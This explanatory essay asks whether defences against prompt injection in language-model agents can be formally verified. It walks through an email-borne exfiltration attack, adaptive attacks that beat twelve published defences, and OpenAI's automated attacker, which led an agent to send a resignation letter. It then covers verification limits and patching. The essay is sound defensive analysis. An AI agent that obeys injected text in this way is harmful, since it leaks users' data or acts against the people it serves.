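# Can defences against prompt injection be proved secure? Formal verification, patching and the lessons of operating systems

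## What prompt injection is and what a security proof claims

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. An attacker places instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to instruct it. The term dates from 2022. The attack does the most harm when it targets agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them call tools, for example to send an email, fetch a page or delete a file. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation, publishes a guide to the main security risks of applications that use language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the guide for the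 third year running. On recorded incidents alone, it would not have reached the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop the attack, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the public record cannot confirm it.

Researchers and companies have proposed many defences. Most come with test results, and a few come with a proof. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a precise description of a system has a stated property. The question is whether anyone can do this for a defence against prompt injection in a way that is useful to the agent's user.

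### From a request to a leak

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small formal example that shows the whole mechanism of prompt injection. In plain language, Alice has an assistant agent that can read her inbox and open web pages, and that holds her account number in its memory.

1. Alice asks the assistant to summarise an email that has just arrived.
2. The software fetches the email and adds its text to the model's input, next to Alice's request.
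3. The email comes from an attacker. It contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's website and to write the account number into the page's address.
4. The model obeys. Its next output is a request to the tool that opens web pages, and the software carries the request out.
5. The attacker's server receives the address, and with it the number. What page comes back makes no difference.
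6. The assistant returns to its task and gives Alice her summary.

Security engineers call the transfer of private data to an attacker exfiltration. Alice may well notice nothing, because she still gets her summary, one step later. Neither tool malfunctioned, since the inbox tool returned the right email and the web tool opened the address it received. The problem began when the email's text entered the model's input.

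That input, including Alice's request and the email, is a single stream of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model processes text. Developers put tags around each part to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to give each part a different degree of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal activity of several models to see whether the tags have the intended effect. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages of web text in different tags, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they applied it to a conversation about gardening. The classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That average was 83% when the researchers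 removed every tag and 85% when they put the whole conversation in user tags.

So the style of the text determined the result, and the tag had little effect. The gardening test used one model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. They also made 1,000 attempts to exfiltrate data through an agent. The success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, and other features of the attacks may have contributed to it. Still, it fits the simplest explanation of Alice's case, which is that the model treats a sentence in an email as a user's request because it reads like one.

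Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. They use parameterised queries, which pass a value to the database in such a way that it can never run the value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have such a fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate machinery for data and for instructions. This argument is about the model, and it leaves open whether the software around the model could refuse the request in step 4. David C recommends safeguards of that sort, with no language model in them.

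### Who attacks, and what goes wrong

Alice's email is an indirect injection, because the attacker never touches the assistant and only writes something that it will later read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. That older case is direct injection, as when a customer types text into a shop's chatbot to override the shop's instructions. It overlaps with jailbreaking, in which users try to get past the rules that a model's designer has set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whether the attack defeats the designer's intent, as in a jailbreak, or the user's, as in a prompt injection. Indirect injection is the harder case for agents,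 because the victim is an honest user and anyone who can send an email can attempt it.

Prompt injection can do harm without leaking data. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and an applicant who hides a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him. The attacker gets the decision he wants, though nothing secret leaves the recruiter's system. An email to Alice could likewise make her assistant delete files, write to her colleagues or, less noticeably, make the summary false. Greshake and colleagues already listed wrong summaries among the dangers.

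This distinction matters for a proof because a theorem about leaks does not cover deletions. Dongol's theorems concern only leaks, and he says that attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything are out of scope.

### The four parts of a proof

The phrase "provably secure" is incomplete without a formal description of the system, a property the system is supposed to have, an attacker, and assumptions about the world in which the system runs. In Alice's case, the description would state which tools the assistant has, in what order it works and which requests the software carries out. The property might be that nothing the attacker receives depends on her account number. The attacker can write any email he likes and can see whatever arrives at his server. One assumption is that the assistant can reach the internet only through its tools.

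The property is false for the assistant described so far, and the six steps above are the counterexample. The property holds if the software withdraws the web tool as soon as the assistant first reads untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written. This kind of rule is called a fence. The model may still obey the email and request the attacker's page, but the software refuses the request, so nothing reaches the server. Dongol proves that the property holds with this fence for a wide class of possible model behaviours, including the worst ones.

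The proof does not extend to other properties, even with the same software around the model. It does not show that the model never obeys an email, because here the model did obey and the software did not act on the result. Nobody has proved that Alice gets an accurate summary either, since the attacker's text is still in the model's input when it writes the summary. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the assistant is useful since, as Dongol points out, software that refuses every request leaks nothing.

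The assumed attacker is just as easy to change. If he can read an error log in which the software records each refused request with its full address, he gets the account number even though the fence worked as its designer intended. Dongol therefore distinguishes between an attacker who sees only the messages that reach him, one who can also time the agent's steps, and one who sees refusals too. An agent may be secure against the weakest of these attackers and insecure against the others.

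The last part of a security proof is its assumptions. Suppose that the window in which Alice reads her summary loads images automatically, and that the summary contains an image whose address includes her account number. The window requests the image without going through the software that enforces the fence, and the request leaks the number to the attacker. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to Alice's system. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a real deployment would have to meet before his theorems apply to it. This failure would break the assumption that showing the user a reply causes nothing that the attacker can observe.

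### What the proof is about

Talk of "proving the AI secure" causes much confusion when it doesn't specify what the proof is about. If the proof is about the model, the claim would be that this particular model never outputs a request for the attacker's page, whatever email it receives. Such a proof would have to account for the model's billions of numerical parameters and every text that could reach it.

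The proof could instead cover the software around the model. It would claim that this software carries out only the requests its settings permit, whatever the model outputs. Because the proof assumes nothing about the model's output, nobody needs to understand how the model works, and a buyer could replace it with another without invalidating the proof.

But even correct software could leak Alice's number, because its settings might permit it. Dongol describes the enforcing program by three settings: the tools the agent has at the start, the tools that a trusted input adds, and the tools the agent loses when it first reads untrusted content. The assistant that leaks and the assistant with the fence run the same program, but the list of tools to remove is empty for the first and contains the web tool for the second. A proof that the program enforces its settings holds for both assistants,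 while a proof that Alice's number stays private holds only for the one with the fence. So a vendor could truthfully advertise verified software and still ship it with settings that allow the leak.

### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

The trusted computing base consists of all the parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The other parts can fail, or even be hostile, without invalidating the security claim. A designer who wants a proof therefore wants this base to be small. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, gives the clearest early statement of what belongs in it.

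The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write and run his own programs. Defences around the machine don't stop someone who already has access, nor do they stop a language model that holds Alice's permissions while it follows a stranger's instructions. Anderson and his panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. They set three requirements. The monitor must be tamper-proof. The system must invoke it on every attempt. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it meets the other two requirements.

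Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on a program's behalf, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine completely. Anderson held that certifying a system as secure requires both a proof that the design is secure on paper and a separate demonstration that the real program matches the design. He acknowledged that the scheme did not cover everything, leaving out matters such as the identification of users, the physical protection of the machine and the reliability of the hardware.

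*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies the scheme to agents. It puts the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy and the reference monitor inside the trusted computing base, and leaves the model outside. In Alice's assistant, the monitor would be the short piece of code that compares each request with the list of tools still available. An email must have no way to change that list, and no request may bypass the monitor, as the self-loading image's request does. The code must also stay short enough to analyse. A popular alternative, a second language model that judges the first one's requests, is far too large for that. The paper adds that no formal specification exists of what the second model should allow, so there would be nothing to prove it against.

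### Why testing cannot settle the question

The usual measure of a defence is its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. A test can show that an attack works, but it can't show that none does, however many attempts fail, because the claim that Alice's number is safe covers every possible email. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible emails of 100 tokens.

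Even a large sample of failed attacks does not prove that a defence is secure. Suppose that testers send 1,000 injected emails and none succeeds. They can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below roughly 0.3%, but only for emails drawn in the same way as the sample, and an attacker can send other kinds. He can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give him a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

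Security researchers therefore insist on testing defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or revises with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues ran such attacks on 12 published defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences rely on arranging the prompt more carefully. Attacks from a fixed test set had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

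Better attacks make for better tests, but a system that withstands them may still have flaws. Anderson had already made this point about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into the computers of his day. They could find flaws, but if a team failed to get in, the system's security was still unknown (none of the teams he knew of had failed). Cryptographers avoid this problem by proving their claims for all attackers within a stated limit, such as a limit on computing power, and a proof about an agent has to generalise in the same way. Unlike a proof, though, a test can run the actual product, including whatever the formal description left out. A tester who opened Alice's summary in its real window might well have found the image problem.

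People who accept this still disagree about where to put the effort. Some argue that nobody can yet verify the language model itself, so no claim of security should rest on a proof about it. Others would treat prompt injection like faults in ordinary software, by repeatedly finding and patching weaknesses. A third group wants the system around the model to enforce security, much as an operating system confines untrusted programs. Still others would switch off the risky functions in a lockdown mode, which is less convenient and which users would turn on only when they need it.

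## The case that the language model itself cannot yet be verified

A proof about the model would show that one particular model never requests the attacker's page, whatever email it reads. People who think nobody can produce such a proof today give three reasons, which differ a good deal in strength. First, nobody has formally defined what it means to obey an injected instruction. Second, a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all. Third, the tools that can reason about many inputs at once work only on networks far smaller than a modern language model.

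### What the proof would have to show

Researchers were proving properties of neural networks, mostly image classifiers, years before anyone worried about prompt injection. The property they study most is local robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines a network as locally robust at a picture x₀ of class c if it assigns class c to every picture x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen small distance. For example, a network that recognises a stop sign must still recognise it when any of the picture's pixels get slightly lighter or darker. This definition is precise because the distance is a number and the class comes from a fixed list.

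Neither the distance nor the class has an obvious counterpart for Alice's assistant. The number of words changed in an email doesn't measure how much its meaning has changed, since adding "not" reverses the meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. The attacker can also write whatever he likes, so he doesn't have to stay close to a harmless email. And where a classifier has one correct class for each input, an email has many good summaries, and nobody has a list of them.

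An alternative is to define failure directly, as obeying an instruction found in untrusted content. Dongol explains why this is imprecise with the example of an assistant that Alice allows to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker's email instructs the assistant to send her availability but doesn't ask for a meeting. The assistant obeys and so fails by this definition, but the attacker has learnt only what he could have learnt by asking for a meeting.

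In other cases it is unclear whether the model followed an injected instruction at all. Nasr and colleagues attacked a model whose task was to judge the sentiment of a text, and got it to sort texts into spam and normal messages instead. The successful text redefined some of the task's terms, a technique they describe as potentially very hard to detect. A model that accepts a new definition may have followed an instruction or used information in the text.

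Some properties of a model's output are easy to state, for example that it contains no request for a page outside a given list. Ordinary software can check each output for such properties before acting on it, so a theorem about the model would add little. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of check on secrets that developers put in a model's instructions. Across more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter with fixed rules, in separate code, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells verification tools, and a filter catches only what its rules describe. Still, the result fits the general pattern that software can often enforce a property if someone can write it down. The remaining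 properties, such as the accuracy of a summary, are mostly ones that nobody knows how to write down.

The closest attempt at a formal property of language comes from an annual contest for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with two small sentence classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers took such a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning and used a language model to turn each variant into a point with 30 coordinates. They drew the smallest box containing all these points, and the tools had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

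This is a real theorem, but it covers only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It does not cover the language model that produced the coordinates. A variant that nobody generated may also fall outside the box.

### The number of possible inputs

Even short emails are too numerous to test one by one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 strings of 50 tokens, and a verifier that can only run the model and look at its output might have to try them all.

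However, a large number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10^1466 possible pictures, far more than the strings above. Yet Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a completed proof for a network that classifies pictures of this size. This is possible because each number stays within a small range, and verification tools reason about all the combinations at once.

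Emails don't form a box of this kind. A developer could draw one around the internal representations of a few similar emails, as in the benchmark for sentences, but Alice needs a guarantee for every email. Researchers have proved properties over a network's entire range of inputs, though only for small networks. One benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues requires a safety property to hold in every state of a simple control system. Its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

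Emails might have some other structure that a proof could use. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores this possibility by using formal language theory to relate transformers, the networks behind today's language models, to simpler abstract machines. If this works, a proof could cover many strings at once without placing them in a box.

### Why the existing tools do not scale

Each neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, most commonly ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons have a positive sum, the entire network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. An exact solver searches through these on-off patterns for one that violates the property, and proves the property if it rules all of them out.

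A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Good solvers discard most of them in large groups, but this is not guaranteed to work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that the paper introducing the Reluplex solver showed that the problem is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It calculates, layer by layer, a range that certainly contains each neuron's value. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of what goes wrong. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and suppose the network computes

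y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2. A tool that uses only these two ranges can show only that z lies between −4 and 4. In fact x₂ cancels out and z = 2x₁, so z lies between −2 and 2. The tool would therefore be unable to prove that z stays below 3, although this is true. The method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, but it often returns "unknown".

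A sharper method, CROWN, expresses its bounds as linear formulas in the original inputs, so x₂ cancels. It still loses some precision at each ReLU neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative, because it replaces the bent function with two straight lines that enclose it. The losses from crude bounds can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested networks with 256 neurons per layer, comparing CROWN with a version that used plain ranges in some places. The two sets of bounds differed by about 4 to 6 with four layers and by about 750 to 790 with six.

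The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, has won the contest every year since 2021 by combining the two approaches. It first propagates bounds. If they are too loose, it splits the problem in two, for instance by whether a particular neuron is on or off, and tries again on each half. Repeated splitting can also take exponential time.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin built a test network with about a billion weights and a single hidden layer. Calculating its bounds took roughly 27 GB on one graphics processor, and they halved this by spreading the work over two. In this test they measured only memory, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything. So a tool can load a very large, shallow network today, but we can infer little from this about a deep one.

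The largest network in the 2025 contest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools attempted to verify it, though they did not necessarily succeed on every problem. The contest's dedicated transformer benchmark contained two far smaller image classifiers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Its designers made them narrow and shallow and simplified one of their components because transformers are hard to verify. The resulting classifiers were right only about 60% of the time.

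VGGNet16 and the small transformers were still among the benchmarks a year later. One of the models that Ye and colleagues examined for role confusion, gpt-oss-20b, has about 20 billion parameters, roughly 145 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than 250,000 times as many as the transformers in the benchmark. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but some openly released ones have around a trillion parameters.

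Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find than for a simple weighted sum. A language model also feeds each token it generates back into its input, so to show that it never requests a certain page, a verifier would have to follow this process over dozens of tokens.

Several groups are working on verifying transformers (*Vertex-Softmax*, 2026; *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026; *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, 2026), and *BEAVER* (2025) proposes a deterministic verifier for language models. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

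The verifiers can be wrong too. In the main track of the 2025 contest, three of the seven tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, which no real computer uses for these networks. Anyone who relied on a verifier's result would therefore have to include the verifier in the trusted computing base, or have it produce a proof that a simpler program could check.

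### Guarantees that treat the model as a black box

The best reply to this case is that a useful proof may not need to look inside the model. Certified robustness is a guarantee that a system's answer stays the same under every change to the input up to a stated size. A developer can sometimes get this guarantee by running the model several times on different parts of the input and combining the answers by a simple rule.

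An assistant that answers questions from passages it finds on the web usually puts them all into one input, so a single malicious passage can affect how the model treats the rest. Under a method called isolate-then-aggregate, the software instead gives the model one passage at a time, collects an answer for each and takes a vote.

Suppose there are ten passages, and that without any attack eight would lead to the answer "Paris" and two to "Lyon". An attacker who controls one passage can change at most one vote. The worst he can do is to move it from the winner to the runner-up:

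- With two corrupted passages the vote is 6 to 4, and "Paris" still wins.
- With three it is 5 to 5, and the attacker has forced a tie.

If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, then k corrupted passages cannot change the result as long as a − k > b + k, or equivalently k < (a − b)/2. The same reasoning applies when the vote may already include corrupted passages. If the software counts 8 votes to 2 and at most two passages are corrupt, the winner would have been the same without them.

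This is a proof against prompt injection in a system that contains a language model, and none of the three reasons applies to it. The property has an exact definition, which is that the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. The size of the attack is measured by the number of passages, regardless of what they contain. Nobody has to analyse the network, because the theorem assumes only that each answer depends on one passage and not on the others.

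Voting wouldn't help Alice much, though, because her assistant has to summarise a single email and the attacker wrote all of it. It works best for questions with short answers that several sources give independently, and does poorly when the answer combines facts from different passages. The guarantee also covers only the final answer. If each of the ten runs could open web pages, one corrupted passage could make a run send Alice's account number to the attacker before the vote. The assumed limit on the number of corrupted passages may also fail, since someone who can plant one page on the web can perhaps plant five.

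Other methods of this type have similar drawbacks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks that makes several copies of a prompt, alters each at random and combines the results. It concludes that provable defences are harder to build for language models than for smaller models, mainly because of their size, and that these defences often add overhead and reduce usefulness.

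*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) goes further in one respect, offering what it describes as the first certified guarantees for generated text, including the tool calls of agents. But these guarantees apply to attackers who tamper with the training data, so they don't cover Alice's attacker, who sends an email to a model that has already been trained.

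### A proof about tokens of different trust

Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, makes the bolder claim that it is mathematically impossible for untrusted text to influence trusted text in his architecture, which can be added to an existing model without retraining. If this claim covered Alice's case, it would answer much of the argument that models cannot yet be verified.

The architecture labels every token with a trust level based on its source. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by text from the user, tools, documents and the web. A cryptographic signature protects each label, so an attacker who writes a web page can't pass the text off as the user's. Gupta proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. This property is useful, but it only establishes where the text came from.

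The main theorem concerns attention, the mechanism by which one token affects the processing of another. To process a token, the model scores each earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one and mixes in information from those tokens according to their weights. If the software sets a score to minus infinity, the weight is exactly zero and no information passes. Gupta proves, one layer at a time, that if token p has lower trust than token q, the model's final internal state at q doesn't depend on p. Attention is the only route between positions, so if the software blocks it in every layer, nothing can get from p to q, either directly or through other tokens.

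The argument is sound if the software blocks the flow of information in the right direction, but Gupta's printed formula blocks it in the opposite one. The formula lets token i draw on token j only when i has equal or higher trust than j. High-trust tokens can therefore draw on low-trust ones, which contradicts the theorem. The printed rule would work for keeping secrets in trusted text away from untrusted text, which is another of Gupta's goals. Perhaps the formula is only a mistake in the paper, and the software does something else.

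Suppose the rule is the right way round. The developer's instructions and Alice's request normally come before the email, and models such as the one Gupta tested draw only on earlier tokens. The email therefore had no influence on the model's internal state at the tokens of Alice's request, even without the architecture. Any harm to her would come from the text the model writes next, including its requests to tools.

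Gupta gives each generated token the lowest trust level of anything that came before it. After the model has read the email, its reply is no more trusted than the email. The theorem rules out influence only on tokens with a higher trust level, so the email can still influence the reply and the request for the attacker's page. The formula as printed would be even worse for Alice, because the reply could draw on the email but not on Alice's request, which has a higher trust level than the reply.

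A stricter rule could stop the email from affecting the reply at all, but then the model couldn't summarise it. The information Alice wants and the attacker's instruction both reach the reply through attention. To block only the instruction, the architecture would have to distinguish between using a sentence as information and obeying it, and nobody has managed to define that distinction.

Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded against a protected version of Llama 3 8B, whereas about half succeeded against the unprotected model. The protection increased the time to produce an answer from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. The prompts came from two fixed collections, so the test doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could do. Gupta also acknowledges that the architecture doesn't stop one text from attacking another of the same trust level, as when both are web pages.

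### Training a model to separate instructions from data

Developers can also train a model to make the distinction without defining it. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two defences from 2024 and 2025, train the model on examples with injected instructions so that it learns to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for data. This approach comes with no proof of security, but its supporters hope that a model that has seen enough examples will handle new attacks correctly.

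Nasr and colleagues tested both of these among their 12 defences. Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better candidates. They ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of token would help. The researchers found these unreliable for text.
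- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the candidates, and training rewards it for those that work.
- Their search method keeps the best candidates and has a language model produce variations on them, much as a breeder would.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences by hand.

The researchers chose whichever method seemed most promising for each defence, with these results:

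| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| More careful prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 96% to 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | Every case tested for StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
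| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows its design |

The figure for MetaSecAlign is the most informative about separation by training, because the same defence had allowed only 2% of attacks from a fixed test set. Many successful attacks on the trained models imitated messages from the system's developer, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that style matters more than the tags.

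MELON has a reasonable design, but attackers can exploit it. It runs the model once with the user's request and again with a harmless request in its place. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats the call as coming from the untrusted text. Attackers found texts that caused the call only in the run with the user's request.

On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded every time.

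The percentages aren't comparable, since the researchers tested each defence on the benchmarks that its designers had used. They also assumed a well-equipped attacker, who could see, for example, how confident a detector was in each verdict. Someone who sends Alice an email usually can't see that, but a security claim has to hold against well-equipped attackers too.

The study is strong evidence against relying on these 12 defences, but it isn't evidence that separation by training is impossible. Nasr and colleagues note that one kind of training did make image classifiers meaningfully more robust. Developers search for new attacks during this training, and the classifiers become more robust only to the types of attack they search for. Retraining language models on newly found attacks is similar, and it too would improve test results without providing a proof.

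A new architecture could give the model a more reliable signal, for example by marking the source of each token in its internal representation, where an attacker can't type. But the model would still have to learn from examples how to use the mark, and a proof that it had learnt this correctly would face the same difficulties as any other proof about a large network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with processors, which can mark an area of memory so that nothing stored there can run as a program. The hardware enforces that rule whatever the memory contains, and language models have no equivalent.

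### "Not yet" or "never"

The argument from scale supports only the claim that language models cannot be verified yet. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the tools have improved greatly on the networks that people want to verify. One of the oldest benchmarks uses small networks of 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Some of its problems originally took days, and a few runs never finished. The contest now allows less than two minutes per problem. No theorem rules out similar progress on networks with billions of parameters, but nothing guarantees it.

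A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone ever to verify it by trying them all, even with faster computers. This limit doesn't apply to methods that reason about many inputs together.

The lack of a definition is the most serious of the three obstacles, because better tools would not remove it. A verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would still need a formal property to prove. If the same sentence can be a legitimate instruction in one context and an attack in another, as some argue, then no rule based on the text alone can distinguish the two. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The record so far makes this plausible, but the paper does not prove it.

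Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that a certain kind of wrapper, a program that rewrites each input before the model reads it, can never stop every input that isn't strictly safe. The proof assumes that the wrapper leaves every safe input unchanged, so that the model stays useful, and that it is continuous, so that similar inputs remain similar. An input exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe has safe inputs arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper changes none of these, so by continuity it can't change the boundary input either, and that input reaches the model even though it isn't strictly safe.

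This result is weak on its own, because an input on the boundary is only borderline unsafe. Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions to show that clearly unsafe inputs also get through. They have a similar result for discrete inputs such as text, which doesn't rely on continuity. They say their theorems don't rule out defences that change the model's training or architecture, or that give up some usefulness. The theorems also don't rule out proofs of narrower properties, such as the guarantee that two corrupted passages out of ten can't change an 8 to 2 vote.

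## The case for finding and patching weaknesses, as with ordinary software

Nobody has proved that Windows, Android or the Linux kernel is secure, and all three receive security fixes throughout the year. Banks and hospitals rely on such systems anyway. Researchers find and report flaws, vendors fix them and test the fixes, and attackers have to spend more to find the next one. Some people think developers should treat prompt injection the same way. An assistant needn't withstand every possible email to be worth using, as long as attacking it costs more than most attackers will pay.

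Finding and patching weaknesses doesn't require a definition of obeying an injected instruction, which formal verification needs and better verification tools would not supply. A tester can tell that an attack has worked when Alice's account number arrives at his server, and he doesn't need to understand the neural network to do so.

OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that it aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents a tool for finding such attacks, describes a growing view that the weakness can be contained but probably never eliminated.

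### The cycle for a program and for a model

The cycle starts when someone finds an input that makes the system do something it shouldn't. This might be a malformed file that makes an ordinary program run an attacker's code, or text that makes an agent send private data to a stranger.

Next, the finder reports the flaw to the vendor, and prompt injection already fits this software security practice. For example, the security firm Aim reported EchoLeak, an attack on the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025, and the fix had reached users by 11 June, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Willison, 2025). The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft published an advisory that classified it as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

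The two cycles differ most in the fix. In a program, an engineer traces the fault to particular lines, changes them, and can then explain why the malformed file no longer works. A model has no such lines to change, so its developer collects successful attacks and trains the model to carry on with the user's task despite them. This training slightly changes a great many parameters, so nobody can point to the change that stopped a given attack.

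A fix is easier to distribute when the model runs on its developer's servers, because every user gets the new version at once. Owners of laptops and phones often put off updates for weeks.

Retesting a language model after a fix is harder than retesting ordinary software. Most programs respond to the same input in the same way, so engineers can usually run the old attack once to see whether it still works. A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. A reworded attack may succeed straight away. The developer also has to check that the model can still do its job, since retraining can affect any of its abilities.

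### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI automated the search for attacks on Atlas. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model that attacks the browser's agent. This model develops each attack in a loop:

1. It drafts a text that contains an injected instruction.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which works out how the agent would behave if it came across the text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
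4. The attacking model uses the record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before it commits to a final version.

The record of the agent's reasoning gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, because the company doesn't show users the full reasoning. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. The attacker could also steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

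In OpenAI's published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, obeys it, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against attacks that currently succeed against it, and one of these versions had reached all Atlas users by December 2025. The company also uses the attack records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, and it adds techniques from real attacks to the same process. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the aim is to stay ahead of adversaries (Fortune, 2025).

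OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the retraining. The resignation letter shows that the automated attacker finds serious weaknesses, but without figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether each round of searching finds fewer of them than the last. OpenAI expects its attacker to improve as language models improve, and better models will help outside attackers too.

### The attack rates that developers report

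Developers publish some figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared what four companies had disclosed about models from around spring 2026. Anthropic reported injection tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings: tool use, coding, browsing and control of a computer. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, from one test of known attacks on the model's connections to other services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta had one test for its Llama models.

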